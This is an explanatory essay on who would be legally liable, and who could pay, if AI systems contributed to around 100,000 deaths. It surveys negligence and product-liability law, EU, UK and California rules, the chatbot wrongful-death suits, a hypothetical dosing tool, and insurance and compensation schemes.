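Two similar crashes do not by themselves prove that the product is at fault. Both airlines were from poorer countries, so people who blamed the pilots could treat the second crash as further evidence of bad training. Investigators can test the two explanations by checking whether the same airlines crash other aircraft as often, and whether crews elsewhere also have trouble with the suspect aircraft. NHTSA's findings on Autopilot were persuasive partly because hundreds of drivers with nothing in common except the car are unlikely to share a personal failing. The agency found crashes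 in which drivers took evasive action late or not at all, across all versions of Tesla's hardware and in many different circumstances.

Repetition also changes each party's share of the total fault. Suppose a driver-assistance system contributes to 50,000 crashes that kill two people each, and juries divide the fault in every crash as in Benavides, with 67% going to the driver and 33% to the manufacturer. Each driver is in only one crash, so each bears about 0.0013% of the fault for all 100,000 deaths. The manufacturer bears 33% of it, nearly 25,000 times as much as any one driver, even though each driver bears about twice the manufacturer's share of a single crash.

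If all 50,000 crashes happened on the same day, nobody would blame them all on careless drivers. Spread over ten years, they would come to about 14 a day, each with a distracted driver and a separate police report. The same is true of doctors who approve doses from a faulty tool. Each hospital might see a few deaths a year and discipline a few doctors before anyone compared cases across hospitals.

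When a single decision kills 100,000 people, investigators have no series of cases to compare. If a commander approved a strike on a dam that software had proposed, the death toll alone would give them no more reason to suspect the software than if ten people had died. They would have to look for near misses, such as other proposals with the same error that a reviewer caught in time.

Someone also has to be able to compare the cases. A private settlement can keep evidence out of court, and a company may withhold it even in open litigation. In October 2025, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports. An outside expert had retrieved records of the crash that the company had denied having.

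## Who would be legally liable for 100,000 deaths, and could they pay?

No legal system lets people sue an AI system, so the victims' families would have to sue the companies and people behind it. Some of those defendants would probably be liable, but almost none could pay in full. The US government values a life at about $14 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of new rules, which puts 100,000 deaths at about $1.4 trillion.

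### Grounds for a claim

In a negligence claim, the family argues that the defendant was careless. The family has to show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the death. California holds everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of a bill on AI.

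The death must also be a foreseeable enough result of the carelessness, a requirement American lawyers call proximate cause. This matters most when a person acted after the AI did. *On Defining "Killer AI"* (Summers and Coronado, 2023) suggests counting the human decisions between a system's output and the harm, and requiring more of them to clear the system when the potential harm is greater. Under that test, a doctor's approval alone would not clear a tool that proposes drug doses. Courts usually ask whether the later decision was foreseeable, rather than counting decisions. The result for the dosing tool would often be the same, since its developer expects doctors to approve most of the doses it proposes.

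Product liability is a form of strict liability, which means the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes without proof of fault. The rule is less strict in many US states, where a design is defective only if a reasonable, safer design was available. A stricter rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where the company has to pay even if nothing was defective. Ordinary driving or hospital software probably wouldn't count as abnormally dangerous, especially if it is safer than the people it replaces.

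Criminal prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The British prosecution of the company that ran the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise collapsed, and in 2007 Britain passed a law that makes a company guilty of manslaughter if gross failures in its management cause a death. The main penalty is a fine, and fines can be tiny compared with the harm. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started, and paid about $3.5 million, or about $40,000 per death. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, as Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports.

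### California, Europe and Britain

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to a hospital that uses an AI system as well as to its developer.

The section creates no new ground for a claim. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was more at fault. A developer can't argue that its model acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, and for a system that learns, those two defences may be nearly the same.

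The European Union's new rules help victims much more. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that enter the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December that year to write it into national law. It defines software as a product. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) points out.

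A claimant still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes each step easier:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
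- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. A company that controls its software after the sale is liable for defects in its updates and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

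The biggest change for an incident with 100,000 deaths may be that national law can no longer cap a manufacturer's liability to victims. The EU's 1985 directive, which still governs older products, allowed caps. Germany capped strict liability at €85 million for all the deaths and injuries from one defect. That would be €850 for each of 100,000 families, and anyone who wanted more would have to prove fault.

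Proof that someone breached their duties under the EU's AI Act could help victims in court, although the Act itself gives them no right to compensation. The provider (roughly, the developer) of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. A deployer, such as a hospital, must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is far too short for a harm that takes five years to show up in statistics. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed most of these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

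Britain has separate rules for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. Companies that hide or falsify safety information commit a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies. A 2018 law requires the car's insurer to compensate the victim first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A pedestrian's family would not have to prove anything about the software's design. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

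In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including those against operators, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The law therefore gives European patients more help in suing the maker of an AI tool than in suing a hospital that used it carelessly.

Two bills in the US Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when doctors and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish how the systems work and where they fail. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

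### What courts have decided about chatbots

The chatbot cases are the main test so far of how American courts will treat deaths linked to general AI models. By July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicides and other harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The leading cases have either settled or are still open. In December 2026, families were still pressing their claims in San Francisco, including a father from Lebanon whose 15-year-old son had died (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

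The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian, sued on both main grounds, strict liability and negligence. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges a defective design and a failure to warn under each. If a judge decides that a chatbot is not a product, the negligence claims can continue.

OpenAI disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT had told the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Merck could make a similar argument about any Vioxx user who already had heart disease. A jury has to decide whether the product caused the harm when the person was already at risk.

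In the case of the 14-year-old from Florida, the chatbot company Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole claim (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). In May 2025 a federal judge let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, but she made no final decision on whether the chatbot was a product (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle that case and others like it (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Settling spared the families years in court but left other families without a ruling they could rely on.

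The California cases have moved slowly, partly because there are so many. In February 2026, a San Francisco court placed twelve of them in one coordinated proceeding (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The court listed notices of four suits that had arrived in January alone (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). A federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April, a judge let it continue alongside the state case, but only because the two cases did not fully overlap (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

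Claims over attacks by chatbot users raise more directly the question of whether the company could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence looks harder to sustain for the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The victims' families allege that OpenAI had already flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026).

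A suit from October 2026 is the closest to a case about medical AI. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No doctor or regulator appears in that account, so OpenAI would have fewer parties to share the blame with than the developer of a hospital tool would.

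State governments are using a different kind of claim. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly claiming that it presented its products as safe when they were not. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints mention dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence.

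A state that sues over a false safety claim usually does not have to prove that the product killed any particular person, so such suits are promising for slow, scattered harm. American states took a similar approach against tobacco companies, suing over the total cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

### The dosing tool in court

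Suppose the hypothetical dosing tool had official approval and its developer had built it on another company's general-purpose model. Over five years, 600,000 patients treated using it die instead of the expected 500,000. The table lists the likely defendants.

| Defendant | Ground | Main defence | Families' prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unsafe design, no warning about weak kidneys, poor testing | Doctors made the decision; regulators approved the tool | Best of the five, unless approval bars the claim |
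| Supplier of the general model | Defective component | The model worked as described, and the developer misused it | Depends on where the error arose |
| Hospitals | Careless choice of tool, no monitoring of results | They followed normal practice with an approved product | Better for deaths after the first warnings |
| Doctors | Approving an unsafe dose | Most competent doctors would have approved it too | Poor, unless the danger was plain on the screen |
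| Regulator | Careless approval | Legal immunity for official judgements | Very poor |

In the United States, the developer's liability depends on which type of FDA review the tool went through. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that most state-law claims over design and warnings cannot succeed against the maker of a medical device that passed the FDA's full pre-market review. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device cleared through the quicker route for products similar to existing ones. Most AI devices have used the quicker route, so their makers usually lack this protection. Families could therefore receive less compensation if the tool had passed the more thorough review.

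European law protects the developer less. Approval is not itself a defence, and the developer escapes liability only if the law required the design that made the product defective. The doctors' mistakes would not reduce what the developer owes the patients either, although it could try to recover some of that from other companies liable for the product. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, Tesla owed the victims only its 33% share of their losses.

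It would still be hard to prove which deaths the tool caused. Heart deaths are typical of an overdose of heart medicine, so a European court might presume that the tool caused all 600,000. The developer would answer that there is only a one in six chance that the tool caused any given patient's death. Every family would lose if the court accepted this rebuttal, and otherwise the developer would have to pay for 500,000 deaths it did not cause.

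A court could get the total damages right by awarding each family a sixth of its loss. American courts have done something similar since 1980 with DES, a pregnancy drug that harmed the users' daughters. The daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so courts divided the damages among the companies by market share. But the daughters could show that the drug had harmed them, which most families in the dosing case could not.

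None of these claims would help the families of people killed in an air strike abroad. The law that lets people sue the American government excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from wartime combat by American forces. The company that made the targeting software could often argue that it followed the government's specifications. Companies and governments are least likely to have to pay for deaths in war, which is one of the more realistic ways for AI to contribute to 100,000 deaths.

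### The cost of 100,000 deaths

The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million in its guidance for 2024. The figure comes from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a danger expected to kill one of them, they value that life at $13.7 million. For 100,000 deaths, the total is $1.37 trillion.

The amounts assigned to a single death vary widely. The fund that Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 paid about $2.1 million per death on average, which would come to $210 billion for 100,000 deaths. The jury in the Florida Tesla case put the loss from one young woman's death at about $59 million before dividing the fault. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would come to $5.9 trillion.

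How much a company has to pay can depend more on where the victims live than on how many there are. After the Bhopal gas leak, Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had sought. More than 570,000 people shared the compensation, most of them injured survivors, and the families of the dead received about $2,200 each on average. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost only $220 million.

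This table shows how far various sums would go if the families of 100,000 people shared them equally.

| Source of money | Amount | Per death |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal settlement, 1989 | $470 million | $4,700 |
| Merck's main Vioxx settlement, 2007 | $4.85 billion | $48,500 |
| American nuclear accident pool | about $16 billion | $160,000 |
| Tobacco settlement with 46 states, 1998 | $206 billion over 25 years | $2.1 million |
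| OpenAI's valuation, May 2026 | $852 billion | $8.5 million |
| Surplus capital of all American property and liability insurers, end of 2024 | about $1.1 trillion | $11 million |

No row reaches $13.7 million. OpenAI's valuation, from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), reflects what investors expect the company to earn. It isn't money OpenAI could pay out, and investors would expect much less after a disaster. PG&E filed for bankruptcy less than three months after its deadliest fire started. The insurers need their capital for claims on houses, cars and everything else they cover.

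The developer of a medical tool would probably be much smaller than OpenAI. If it had $10 billion in assets and $500 million in insurance, it could pay $13.7 million per death for 766 deaths. Further deaths would cost it nothing, so fear of lawsuits would give it hardly any more reason to prevent a fault that kills 100,000 people than one that kills 1,000.

Insurers are trying to limit their liability for AI. Since January 2026, they have had standard American policy wording that lets them exclude injuries arising from generative AI when they sell ordinary business liability cover. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several insurers had asked regulators to approve broader exclusions. It also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which would be at most $3,000 per death if 100,000 people died.

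Their main worry is common-cause failure. An insurer can cover a large claim from one hospital with premiums from thousands of others. But if all the hospitals use the same faulty model, they all claim at once.

### Paying for harm that no company can afford

Many countries require drivers to buy liability insurance, and AI developers could face the same rule. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the systems and charge careless developers more. But requiring insurance does not create the capital needed to cover a loss this large. Requiring cover for the full $1.37 trillion would amount to a ban, while requiring $1 billion would leave more than 99.9% of the loss uninsured.

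The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Liability ends when this pool of about $16 billion runs out, and Congress then decides whether to provide more.

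This gives reactor owners a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. The same terms would raise much less money from AI, about $1.3 billion from five leading developers. Critics of the act also consider the limit on liability a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the risk above that limit.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes making the state the insurer of last resort and charging developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. The fee would not necessarily bankrupt them. For example, a 1% chance by 2050 of an accident that kills 100,000 people is about 0.04% a year, for an expected cost of roughly $570 million a year. But that probability estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so a fair fee might be anything from $57 million to $5.7 billion a year. If the government set it too low, taxpayers would subsidise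 the riskiest developers. The new EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", when the liable companies are insolvent, but does not require states to set one up.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose one type of fault causes 1,000 small incidents for every disaster that costs $1.37 trillion, and the developer could pay only $20 billion of that. Spreading the remaining $1.35 trillion across the small incidents would add about $1.35 billion in punitive damages to each. The developer would then face the full expected cost of the risk before the disaster,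 while it was still solvent.

Estimating that ratio would be very hard, and two juries could easily differ by a factor of 100. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a small incident did $1 million of damage, Weil's penalty in this example would be 1,350 times as large. Developers who knew that one reported incident could cost them a billion dollars would also have a strong reason to hide it or settle privately.

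The proposal suits cars better than the dosing tool. If a fleet briefly stopped braking in low sun and injured three people, a court could treat those injuries as a clear warning and act on it. The dosing tool's first victims would be elderly heart patients whose deaths would not seem unusual, so there might be no lawsuit in which to award the damages.
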